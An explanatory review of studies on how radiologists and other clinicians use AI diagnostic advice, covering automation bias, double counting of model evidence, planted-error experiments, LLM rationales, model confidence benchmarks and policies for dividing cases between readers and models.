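When the radiologists saw the model's predictions, the average gap between their probabilities and the model's fell by 18.3%, but they got no closer to the panel's verdicts. Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy by how far a probability was from the panel's verdict, so a radiologist who gives 80% to a condition that the panel considers present has a deviation of 0.20. The average deviation was 0.226 with the X-ray alone. Seeing the predictions raised it by 0.003, which is indistinguishable from no change, while seeing the clinical history reduced it by 4.0%. The predictions also made the radiologists about 4% slower.

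The result changes slightly under other standards. Predictions reduced the average deviation by 0.006 when the researchers used the panel's average probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict, but increased it by 0.019 when they used the readings of participants who had seen only the X-ray. Predictions had no large benefit under any of the alternative standards.

The average effect was near zero because the predictions helped in some cases and hurt in others. When the model gave a condition a probability below 20%, seeing the prediction brought radiologists' assessments closer to the panel's. When the model's probability was in the middle of the range, seeing it made their probabilities and follow-up decisions worse. Predictions helped radiologists who would otherwise have been unsure, but worsened the assessments of those who would otherwise have been confident that the condition was absent.

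This pattern could partly be an artifact of how the researchers measured accuracy. Suppose that 40 of 100 patients have a condition. A radiologist who gives all of them a 10% probability has an average deviation of 0.42, while one who gives them the correct 40% has an average deviation of 0.48. A radiologist can therefore score worse by becoming properly uncertain. To find out whether the radiologists were making real mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues estimated what an ideal reader would have reported with the same evidence. By the same measure, the predictions would not have made this reader less accurate when the model was uncertain, so the radiologists probably did worse because of how they used the predictions.

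### How the radiologists weighed the evidence

Agarwal and colleagues describe the radiologists' updating with a formula that the economist David Grether introduced in 1980:

log odds with the prediction = b × log likelihood ratio of the prediction + d × log odds without the prediction

The number b is the weight the radiologist gives to the model's evidence, and d is the weight she gives to her own reading. Both are 1 for an ideal reader, who follows Bayes' rule. Here, automation neglect (giving the model's output less weight than it deserves) corresponds to b < d, and automation bias (giving it too much weight) corresponds to b > d.

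The researchers estimated the weights from the 68 radiologists who had read the same cases with and without predictions. In the best-fitting version of the formula, b is 0.26 and d is 0.88. Suppose a radiologist gives a condition a 20% chance, and the model's prediction is eight times as likely if the condition is present as if it is absent. An ideal reader would raise the probability to 67%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist raises it only to 34%, because she treats the prediction as if it were less than twice as likely when the condition is present.

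The second mistake concerns the likelihood ratio itself. An ideal reader would count only what the prediction adds to her own reading of the same image. Agarwal and colleagues compared a model of this ideal behaviour with one in which practising radiologists treat the two readings as independent evidence, and the second model fitted the data much better. They call this mistake signal dependence neglect. Radiologists who make it count the information shared by the two readings twice.

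To estimate these weights, the researchers have to infer what a radiologist noticed on an X-ray from the probabilities she gave without the model. If those probabilities leave out something that she and the model both noticed, the estimates will be off. The size of the automation neglect is also uncertain. When the researchers first corrected each radiologist's probabilities for miscalibration, b rose to 0.60 and d fell to 0.64, so the two weights were nearly equal. The version with independent evidence still fitted best. The evidence that radiologists double count is therefore stronger than the evidence that they greatly prefer their own reading to the model's.

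### Why underweighting alone is harmless and double counting isn't

Giving the model too little weight could explain why good advice failed to help, but if that is a radiologist's only mistake, it can't make her decisions worse than they would be without the model.

Let h be her own log odds, e the log of the evidence that the prediction adds, and t the threshold above which she orders follow-up. Without the model, she orders it if h is above t. An ideal reader with the model would order it if h + e is above t. A radiologist who underweights the model but gives her own reading full weight instead compares h + b × e with t, where b is between 0 and 1.

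The number h + b × e always lies between h and h + e. If the prediction changes the radiologist's decision, the threshold must lie between h and h + b × e, and therefore between h and h + e. An ideal reader would then have changed the decision in the same direction. So the only mistake the radiologist makes by underweighting the model is to keep some decisions she should have changed.

The argument requires d to be exactly 1. With d at 0.88, a radiologist moves slightly toward 50% whatever the model predicts. Suppose she orders a follow-up when she puts the chance of disease above one third, and she gives a patient a 32% chance. A prediction that adds no evidence will move her to 34%, and she will order a follow-up she would not otherwise have ordered. This effect is small at 0.88, but it would be larger at 0.64, the estimate from the corrected probabilities.

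Double counting can push a radiologist in the wrong direction. Suppose that 15% of patients have an opacity, about the average prevalence of the two main findings in the experiment. On one X-ray, the radiologist sees a shadow and estimates a 50% chance of an opacity. The model, which is calibrated, gives 30%. Since 30% is twice the usual rate, the prediction by itself is evidence for an opacity. A radiologist who treated it as independent of her own reading and gave it full weight would raise her estimate to 71%, higher than either original figure.

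But suppose the model also averages about 50% on the scans to which she gives 50%. Its 30% on this scan is then lower than usual for images that look like this to her, so she should go below 50%. If she double counts and also underweights the model, with the estimated weights, she goes up to 56%. Underweighting makes her mistake smaller, but she still moves in the wrong direction.

The radiologists in the experiment did something similar. When the model gave a probability between 20% and 60%, they reported higher probabilities on average with the prediction than without it, while an ideal reader would have reported lower ones. The researchers also sorted the readings by how treating the evidence as independent would distort the model's contribution:

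| If the radiologist treats the readings as independent, she | Share of readings | Observed change in deviation | Change for an ideal reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understates what the prediction adds | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Overstates what it adds | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Mistakes evidence for disease for evidence against it, or the reverse | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

A negative number means the reading moved closer to the panel. Predictions helped in the first row and harmed in the other two, and the average over all three is almost exactly zero. An ideal reader would have improved in every row, by about 0.08 on average, which is roughly a third of the deviation without the model. The radiologists therefore missed a large improvement, even though the AUC of the combined readings was only 0.03 above the model's.

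The fitted formula gets the direction of all three changes right, but it predicts an improvement of only 0.018 in the first row, where the observed improvement was 0.095. Radiologists also lowered their probabilities when the model gave a condition a very low probability. This is inconsistent with a simpler explanation that Agarwal and colleagues tested, that radiologists fear being sued for a missed disease and so report whichever probability is higher, their own or the model's.

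### Dividing the cases between radiologist and model

If radiologists can't use the model's predictions well, a hospital might do better by not always showing them. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best policy for a hospital that knows the model's score and can choose between the model alone, a radiologist alone, and a radiologist who sees the prediction. The policy minimises the cost of errors plus the cost of the radiologist's time, which they set at $10 per case. They estimated from the participants' recommendations that the typical radiologist treats a false alarm as about half as bad as a missed case.

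The calculation uses the radiologists' observed performance under each arrangement, so it doesn't depend on the estimates of b and d. For airspace opacity, the best policy is to let the model decide nearly every case if a missed case costs less than about $100. If the cost is very high, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, and in most of those they should read the X-ray without seeing the model's prediction. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists should work "next to as opposed to with AI".

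Assisted readings are seldom the best choice. When the model's score was low, seeing its prediction improved the radiologists' readings, but the model alone did better and took none of their time. When the model was uncertain, the radiologists did better than the model, but seeing its prediction made their readings worse.

The policy with the fewest costly errors would also save about $4.90 per case in radiologists' time, compared with having an unaided radiologist read every case. This saving may be hard to achieve because the calculation treats one condition at a time. A model may rule out an opacity with high confidence but give an uncertain prediction about the heart. The radiologist then has to open the X-ray anyway, so leaving the opacity to the model saves little of her time.

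The policy also requires the hospital to hide the model's score from the radiologist on many of the cases it sends her. She may guess the score anyway, since she receives only cases on which the model was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that such a system could change what radiologists expect, and they did not test it with radiologists who knew how it worked.

The best division of cases would be very different if radiologists combined the evidence correctly. The share they should read with the model's prediction would then rise sharply once a missed case cost more than $100. The recommendation to separate radiologist and model therefore depends on the radiologists' mistakes, and training that corrected those mistakes would weaken it.

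Alternatively, a radiologist could enter her probability before seeing the model's, and software could combine the two. The AUC of 0.88 comes from this kind of combination. But she might exaggerate her probability if she knew that the model's would otherwise outweigh it. Agarwal and colleagues leave that problem to future research.

### Which radiologists benefit

Although the average effect was zero, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that 48% of the radiologists they could compare on the same cases improved with the predictions. A hospital would like to know in advance which radiologists those are.

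Yu and colleagues (2024) studied data from the same experiment in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*. According to Agarwal and colleagues' summary of the results, neither a radiologist's experience nor her accuracy without the model reliably predicted how much she gained from it. These data therefore don't support giving the software only to junior staff on the theory that they need it most.

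*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) examines whether it matters how accurately radiologists judge their own ability. It follows up an experiment that Martin ran with Caplin and colleagues, in which online workers judged from photographs whether people were over or under 21. AI assistance raised the workers' accuracy by about 6 percentage points on average. It helped more when workers were less accurate on their own, and when their confidence better matched how often they were right.

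Martin compared each radiologist's average confidence with the share of her judgements that were correct. A radiologist who is 85% confident on average and right 85% of the time is perfectly calibrated by this measure. She may still be unable to tell which of her readings are wrong, and she would need to know this to decide well when to override the model.

Martin first used the 68 radiologists who had read the same cases twice. The largest estimated gain, 5.1 percentage points, was for radiologists with low accuracy and good calibration. Those with high accuracy and poor calibration lost an estimated 1.5 points. Overall, the predictions raised accuracy by 1.8 points. This appears to conflict with the finding of no average benefit, but Martin used half of the patients to measure the gain and counted a probability as correct if it fell on the right side of 50%. A radiologist can improve by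 that measure without getting closer to the panel on average.

He then analysed all 227 radiologists. Among those of similar accuracy, each standard deviation of better calibration was associated with an extra gain of 0.49 percentage points. When he left accuracy out of the comparison, the association was almost exactly zero, probably because more accurate radiologists were also better calibrated but had less to gain, so the two tendencies cancelled out. The published coefficients imply a correlation of about 0.7 between accuracy and calibration. A hospital that gave the software to its best-calibrated radiologists without considering their accuracy should therefore expect no extra benefit.

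Even with accuracy held fixed, the result is fragile. It was no longer statistically clear when Martin used only the 33 radiologists who had repeated cases after a break, or when he measured calibration in the usual way, by comparing probabilities with frequencies. He also had not registered the analysis in advance. The result is a plausible lead, but too weak a basis for deciding who should use the software.

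An experiment that changes people's self-confidence is better evidence of a causal effect. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) compared participants whose self-confidence the researchers had calibrated with a control group. When the calibrated participants disagreed with the AI, they more often followed whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI. Their final accuracy was higher than their initial accuracy and the AI's 75%, while the control group did not beat the AI. But the calibrated group had already reached 78% before seeing any advice, so better use of the AI explains only part of their advantage.

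### How the result compares with other experiments

The radiologists' failure to match the model is typical of the wider literature. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. It did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, but better than the people alone when they were better than the AI. Combinations also tended to do worse at making decisions than at creating content.

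One plausible reason is that people who are better at a task are also better at recognising bad advice about it. This would be awkward for hospitals, because they are most likely to buy a model that outperforms their radiologists. But Vaccaro and colleagues' result is an average over very different tasks and participants, so combining radiologists with a model could still work in a particular hospital.

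The chest X-ray result also looks worse than the usual result in the pooled experiments. In those experiments, people with AI did better on average than people without it, though not as well as the better of the person or the AI alone. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment did not clearly do better with AI than without it.

### From stored scans to patients

CheXpert is an academic model from 2019 that shrinks each X-ray to 320 by 320 pixels. With a more accurate model, the policy would probably assign fewer cases to radiologists. Greater accuracy alone wouldn't help radiologists weigh the predictions correctly, because the predictions would still be based on the same image they read. The division of cases is therefore more likely to be out of date than the finding about double counting, although radiologists who have used a tool for years may weigh its predictions differently.

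The panel's verdicts also limit the study, because they can show whether a radiologist moved toward or away from expert opinion, but not whether she found more disease that mattered to patients.

The participants also knew that the cases were old and that no patient depended on their answers. This is less worrying because their accuracy was about the same as that of the Stanford radiologists who had originally read the X-rays, and offering some participants a $120 bonus for accuracy made no detectable difference. But neither the comparison nor the bonus reproduces the threat of a lawsuit or a long-standing habit of trusting a particular tool. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) first circulated the study as a working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research, which does not peer-review its working papers.

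*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in live practice while a hospital system introduced software to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. Across more than 100,000 scans, the radiologists agreed with the software 84% of the time when it flagged an embolism and 97% of the time when it found none. Some rejected half of its positive results, while others accepted nearly all of them.

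Patient mortality did not change, although each radiologist's monthly scans nearly doubled. This is reassuring about the workload, but it doesn't show that the radiologists chose their overrides well. Some patients had another scan within 30 days of a radiologist diagnosing an embolism against the software's reading. On 54% of those later scans, the radiologist and the software agreed that there was no embolism. Some of the overrides may have been false alarms, but in other patients, treatment may have dissolved a real clot before the second scan.

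The radiologists' behavior also changed over time, which an experiment lasting a few sessions can't capture. At first they rejected 30% of the embolisms the software flagged, and by the second year they rejected 12%. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have started checking its marks less carefully. Both explanations predict the same rise in agreement and differ only in what the radiologists do when the software is wrong.

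## Experiments in which the advice is wrong

To find out what experts do when software is wrong, researchers plant errors in its advice and measure how often experts follow them.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had made up the system. Its first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

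| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If the two sets of mammograms were equally hard, a radiologist who ignored the suggestions would have done about equally well in both columns, so the gap shows that the suggestions strongly influenced radiologists at every level of experience. Because every mammogram came with a suggestion, we can't tell how much harm the wrong ones did. For example, if the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, right suggestions raised that by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40.

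The same problem affects any count of individual mistakes. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of residents in breast imaging, counts a resident's answer as automation bias when it matches the AI's incorrect suggestion. But the resident might have made the same mistake alone, so researchers also need to know how often residents give that answer without advice.

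### Susceptibility and net harm

Researchers usually plant errors in these experiments much more often than real tools make them. Planted errors made up 30% of the suggestions in Dratsch and colleagues' main set, and a quarter to a half of the advice in some other experiments. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, therefore warns against applying Dratsch and colleagues' figures directly to practice. These experiments measure how likely an expert is to follow wrong advice. Whether a tool does net harm also depends on how often it is wrong and how much its correct advice helps.

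In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) had clinicians diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure, first without a model and then with one. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants (OR Manager, *Study: AI model explanations fail to combat bias*, 2023). Their accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points with a standard model that came with explanations, and fell by 11.3 points with a systematically biased model.

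Suppose a hospital's model is sound for most patients but biased for one group, such as the very old. On these figures, the model would lower the hospital's overall accuracy only if that group made up more than about 28% of patients. A smaller group would still be worse off, even though the hospital's average could improve.

Experts may also be more likely to follow wrong advice when it is rare. A radiologist who sees a wrong suggestion every few cases has more reason to keep checking than one whose software has been right for months. The experiments could therefore exaggerate how often experts receive wrong advice but understate how likely they are to follow it.

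### False alarms and missed cancers

A model can mark something harmless or fail to mark something dangerous, and experts may resist one of these errors better than the other. A study published in Radiology in July 2026 looked at both. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that Adnan Taib of the University of Nottingham and his colleagues used 60 mammograms, including 14 in which the AI had missed the cancer and another 14 in which it had raised a false alarm. *Automation bias in action*, a meeting abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues on what appears to be the same study, describes 10 readers from England's breast screening programme with a median of 14 years' experience. The researchers tracked the readers' eyes.

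The AI missed 14 cancers. The readers were experienced specialists, and their median sensitivity on these cancers was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The typical reader found 10 of the 14 alone but only 5 or 6 with AI.

The false alarms did no such damage. Median specificity on those 14 cases was 21% without AI and 39% with it, even though the software was wrongly marking the images. But the typical reader with AI still wrongly called more than half of these cases positive, so Hall is too generous in concluding that false alarms are comparatively low-risk because radiologists handled them well. Unaided readers were already wrong on about 11 of the 14, which left little room for the software to make them worse. The AI had probably raised false alarms on images that look suspicious to anyone.

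The eye-tracking offers a possible reason for the missed cancers. On those cases, the readers moved their gaze to a new spot slightly less often with AI (0.44 times a second, compared with 0.47), which Taib and colleagues interpret as a sign of reduced search effort. But a drop of about 6% seems small compared with the loss of almost half the cancers. The readers may also have looked at a cancer and dismissed it because the software had not marked it. Taib and colleagues report that gaze changed only when the AI was wrong, which is odd, since a reader can't see from the screen that a cancer has gone unmarked. Their test set contained few scans that the AI had correctly left unmarked, so they could have missed a similar change on those scans.

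Jessie Gommers and colleagues had 12 screening radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer (HealthDay, *AI support improves breast cancer detection accuracy in mammography*). The radiologists were more accurate with an approved AI system. They also spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast (*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 2025). This helps if the cancer is in one of those areas, but if the AI has missed the cancer, the radiologist spends less time on the part of the breast where it is.

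Taib and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with AI helping on balance. Suppose that the software misses 10% of cancers, and that readers' sensitivity on those cancers falls by 32 points. That lowers overall sensitivity by 3.2 points, which a rise of about 3.6 points on the other 90% would offset. A second study in Radiology, published a week after Taib and colleagues', suggests a benefit. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* reports that AI brought the cancer detection rate of general radiologists closer to that of breast specialists.

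Neither test set resembles ordinary screening, in which about 0.4% of women have cancer. Jeremy Wolfe, a vision researcher at Harvard, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that readers miss a target more often when it is rarer. In Taib and colleagues' set, at least 14 of 60 cases were cancers, so the readers had good reason to search carefully.

### When experience protects

In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions best, but even they rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. Their advantage was clearest when the suggested category was too high. On a measure of how far such suggestions swayed radiologists, the inexperienced scored 4.0, the moderately experienced 2.4 and the very experienced 1.2.

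*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a similar pattern for brain aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. Nine readers each read 20 scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without the AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14. Very experienced readers stayed at 19, even though they had plenty of room to get worse, unlike the readers shown false alarms in Taib and colleagues' study. The numbers are small, but it is plausible that experience helped. One of the false alarms was an infundibulum, a harmless widening where a small artery branches off, which an expert can recognise by looking at the marked spot.

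When the AI misses an abnormality, the reader has to find it herself on an image that the lack of a mark suggests is normal. Experience may therefore protect her much better from false alarms than from misses. An older mammography study supports this, at least for difficult cancers. Fifty professionals read 180 mammograms with and without computer-aided detection, the simpler software that preceded today's models. *Analyzing Barriers and Enablers for the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* reports a reanalysis of the readings by Povyakalo and colleagues. The software raised the sensitivity of the 44 less discriminating readers by 1.6 percentage points on 45 fairly easy cancers, most of which it had marked, but lowered that of the six most discriminating readers by 14.5 points on 15 difficult cancers.

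Computer aid could do more harm to the best readers' detection of difficult cancers, because they were the ones who could have found those cancers unaided. But Povyakalo and colleagues used the same data to classify readers by skill and cancers by difficulty as they did to measure the harm. The top group had only six readers, so the size of the harm is uncertain.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a scoping review, found nine studies in which AI helped experts and non-experts about equally, six in which it helped non-experts more, and two in which it helped experts more. It also found mixed evidence on whether experts follow AI advice less often than non-experts. If experience protects mainly against false alarms, part of the disagreement may come from averaging over false alarms and misses.

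### Radiologists, other physicians and chest X-rays

Familiarity can mean years of practice within a specialty or simply belonging to it. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, compared 138 radiologists with 127 physicians in internal and emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight cases, six with accurate advice and two with inaccurate advice. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half the participants were told that it came from an AI called CHEST-AI, and the others that it came from an experienced radiologist, Dr. S. Johnson.

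The radiologists scored about 40 points higher on accuracy when the advice was accurate than when it was inaccurate, and the other physicians scored about 38 points higher. These figures measure agreement with the advice. Gaube and colleagues counted participants as correct if they agreed with accurate advice or disagreed with inaccurate advice, even if they replaced a wrong diagnosis with another wrong one.

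Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but the label did not significantly affect whether they followed it. A radiologist who says she distrusts AI may be no less likely than her colleagues to follow its incorrect advice.

Gaube and colleagues call physicians "susceptible" if they never recognised inaccurate advice. That applied to 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians. Another 28% of the radiologists and 17% of the others rejected all of the inaccurate advice. These results provide little evidence that some radiologists are consistently more gullible than others, and so little reason for a hospital to single some out for training, because each participant saw only two cases with inaccurate advice. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of accepting the advice in each case, 25% would accept it both times and 25% would reject it both times,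 which is close to what happened. Gaube and colleagues also found that none of the personal characteristics they measured predicted susceptibility.

The same shares imply that radiologists accepted about 50% of the inaccurate advice, while the other physicians accepted about 62%. Specialist training gave some protection, but much less than one might expect. Inaccurate advice was especially damaging in two cases where the disease was in a place readers often overlook, such as behind the heart or at the top of the lung. A physician who knows about these blind spots can check them regardless of the advice. Knowing them is a narrower kind of familiarity than the kind gained from years in the job, and it is easier to teach.

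### Training in AI

A hospital might instead train its doctors to understand the software. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in what large language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

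Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received the flawed set. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. Only three of the six recommendations in the flawed set contained errors, so the loss on those three was presumably about twice as large. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so making the advice optional did not prevent the harm.

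The trial shows that 20 hours of training doesn't make physicians immune to wrong advice. It can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it. It also had no group without AI, so part of the 14-point difference may come from the AI helping the control group rather than harming the others.

### Explanations and well-written reasons

An explanation could let a clinician check whether the model has relied on something irrelevant. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, half the participants saw an image highlighting what the model had used. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the highlights for biased models pointed to irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians who saw them still became less accurate. They may not have understood what the highlights meant, or may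 have assumed that the model had found a connection they didn't know about.

Other experiments support the same conclusion. A study of a tool for choosing psychiatric medication, cited in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, found that explanations did not protect users from deliberately poor recommendations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's prediction. Adding an explanation raised it to 88.5%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

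Explanations may be more useful to people who know less about the task. Morton's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes a later experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which marks on chest X-rays significantly improved the accuracy of internal and emergency medicine physicians. Radiologists became more confident, but their small gain in accuracy was not statistically significant.

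Language models give their reasons in fluent prose, which may be more persuasive than a highlighted image. Jiyoung Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital studied this with 10 readers and 100 chest cases, as reported in AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* (2026). They used mistakes that two models actually made rather than planted errors. GPT-5, given radiologists' written descriptions of the images, was right in 76% of cases. GPT-4o, given the images themselves, was right in 27%.

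Higher expertise multiplied the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by 0.54, while a higher-quality rationale multiplied them by 1.71. If a less expert reader would accept 50% of some set of wrong suggestions, a more expert one would accept about 35%. With a better rationale for the same suggestions, the more expert reader would accept about 48%, which nearly cancels the protection her expertise provides.

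In one case, a 50-year-old woman had a lump in the chest wall. The model wrongly suggested synovial sarcoma, a rare cancer, and supported this with an accurate-sounding description of how the lump looked on CT. Four of five readers accepted the diagnosis. In another case, the model recognised mucormycosis, a dangerous fungal infection, and gave excellent reasons. Three of five readers had initially chosen something else, but all five ended up with the right diagnosis. A hospital that removed the rationales would prevent some mistakes like the sarcoma diagnosis, but would also lose some corrections like these.

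Song and colleagues' comparison can't show how much of the improvement from 27% to 76% came from the radiologists' descriptions, because they also changed the model from GPT-4o to the more capable GPT-5. AuntMinnie nevertheless presents the difference as the effect of the descriptions.

### Does the model's confidence show when to trust it?

A reader could defer when the model is confident and rely on her own judgment when it isn't. Song and colleagues found some support for this, since higher model confidence was associated with readers making better use of the suggestions. The association was weaker among experts, and it is hard to separate from differences in model quality.

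RadLE 2.0, a test developed by the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, measures whether general-purpose AI models report less confidence when they are more likely to be wrong. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes the 2026 version, in which sixteen models diagnosed 200 cases, rated their confidence from 0 to 4, and could answer "I don't know". A correct answer given with high confidence earned full points, a wrong answer given with high confidence lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero.

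The maximum score for the 200 cases was 2,000, so a fully confident correct answer is presumably worth 10 points. A model that answers every case with full confidence and gets 120 right earns 1,200 points and loses 800, for a total of 400. If it had answered "I don't know" in 60 of the 80 cases it got wrong, it would have scored 1,000 with the same number of correct diagnoses.

The radiologists scored 988.7, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists. Many models gave wrong answers with high confidence. Several would have scored much better if they had declined to answer more often, particularly models trained for medicine and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Muse Spark 1.1, rather than the most accurate model, was best at recognising which cases to pass to a human.

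RadLE's scoring rewards answering whenever a diagnosis is more likely right than wrong. That threshold is low if the diagnosis leads to surgery, so a model could score well and still answer too often. The test evaluates general-purpose models, whereas most radiologists who use AI have narrower tools.

In *Answer or Defer?*, Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hospital could use such confidence to divide cases between software and clinicians. They gave eight open-weight models 3,888 single slices from brain MRIs and asked whether each slice showed a tumor or gross abnormality. Of the slices, 1,206 came from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumor, and the rest from healthy volunteers. Each model stated its confidence from 0 to 100. The rule was to accept answers with confidence above some threshold and send the other slices to a clinician.

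For the glioma patients, no threshold kept any model's error rate among accepted answers to 5% or less, even though the researchers looked for the best threshold after seeing the correct answers. With a limit of 10%, they could accept answers for 24.4% of the slices with Gemma-4-12B, but for no more than 2.5% of the slices with any other model.

The reason is clearest for Gemma-4-12B. Its stated confidence averaged about 97% when it said there was a tumor and about 90% when it said there was none, whether or not it was right. A reader could therefore learn almost nothing from its confidence about whether to believe a given answer. Recalibration wouldn't help, because it would leave the order of the answers by confidence unchanged.

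A hospital could easily miss this by testing only on healthy people. InternVL2.5-8B was wrong on fewer than 5% of the healthy volunteers' slices without deferring any cases. It looked safe because it seldom reported a tumor, but it missed 58% of the abnormal slices from the glioma patients.

These were fairly small models reading isolated slices, and the reference standard counted some changes caused by treatment as abnormal. The results don't show that every model's confidence is useless. Tang and Chen (2026), in *OmniMed-Jev*, argue that part of the problem is that language models write a diagnosis as text, so their probabilities apply to the next word rather than the diagnosis. They instead trained a medical model to give a probability for each option on a list. In three of four kinds of task, one measure of the error in its probabilities was 9 to 126 times smaller than for a comparable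 text-writing model, while its answers were about as accurate. They caution that their model also received more detailed training data, and that the results don't show it is ready for clinical use.

People may misuse an algorithm's probabilities even when those probabilities are good. The 227 radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment saw a probability for every condition, but they still double-counted the evidence it shared with their own reading.

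### Reading first, and other remedies

In RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*, Dratsch suggested reducing automation bias by showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The first depends on whether the probabilities are reliable, and the second on whether clinicians can use an explanation.

A simpler remedy is to have the radiologist record her own reading before she sees the advice. She would search the whole image without knowing what the software has marked, which should help most with the cancers the software misses. The hospital would also have a record of its radiologists' unaided readings, which it needs to judge their decisions to override the software.

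Even if the radiologist reads the image first, she may abandon a correct diagnosis after seeing the AI's. Song and colleagues' readers had apparently chosen a diagnosis before they saw the model's, and some still adopted its wrong suggestions. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the radiologists who read each case before seeing the prediction got much the same results as the others. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had revised their assessments of mammograms after seeing the AI's. When they changed the category, some said that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and others that they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI, so they may have become more confident without looking at the image again.

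The order matters in another way if the software relies on the reader's description. AuntMinnie reports an experiment in which 12 readers with different levels of training described 40 brain MRIs and listed their three most likely diagnoses. GPT-4.1 then suggested diagnoses based on those descriptions, and its accuracy closely tracked the quality of the descriptions. A reader who overlooks an abnormality leaves it out of her description, so the model can correct her reasoning about what she saw but can't point out what she missed.

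Gaube and colleagues suggest showing advice only on request, because people tend to give less weight to advice they have chosen to seek. The trial of AI-trained physicians gives little reason to expect this to work, since wrong advice did harm there even though participants were free to ignore ChatGPT. But the trial didn't compare optional with automatic advice, so making advice optional might still reduce the harm.

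A warning about particular cases has better support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 AI-trained physicians and six written cases, three of which came with seriously wrong recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Half the physicians saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a traffic-light color and the average accuracy rating from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

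The trial can't show whether the general accuracy figure or the traffic light made the difference. The errors were also fairly easy for the light to flag, because the researchers had inserted them deliberately. The other three models might often make the same mistakes that ChatGPT makes on its own, and the light would then be green when the physician most needed a warning. A hospital would need to test such a system on mistakes its own software had made before relying on it.

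## Trials and follow-up studies in cancer screening

A hospital that adopts a model will use it for thousands of patients, so it needs to know whether those patients do better overall, counting both the good and the bad decisions that its radiologists make with the model's help. Breast screening is well suited to answering this. Screening finds cancer in only about five or six of every 1,000 women, so researchers need very large numbers of participants, which national programmes have. The programmes also have a standard procedure to compare the model with. In Europe this is often double reading, in which two radiologists read each scan independently. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, point out that double reading doubles the work, although the vast majority of the scans are normal.

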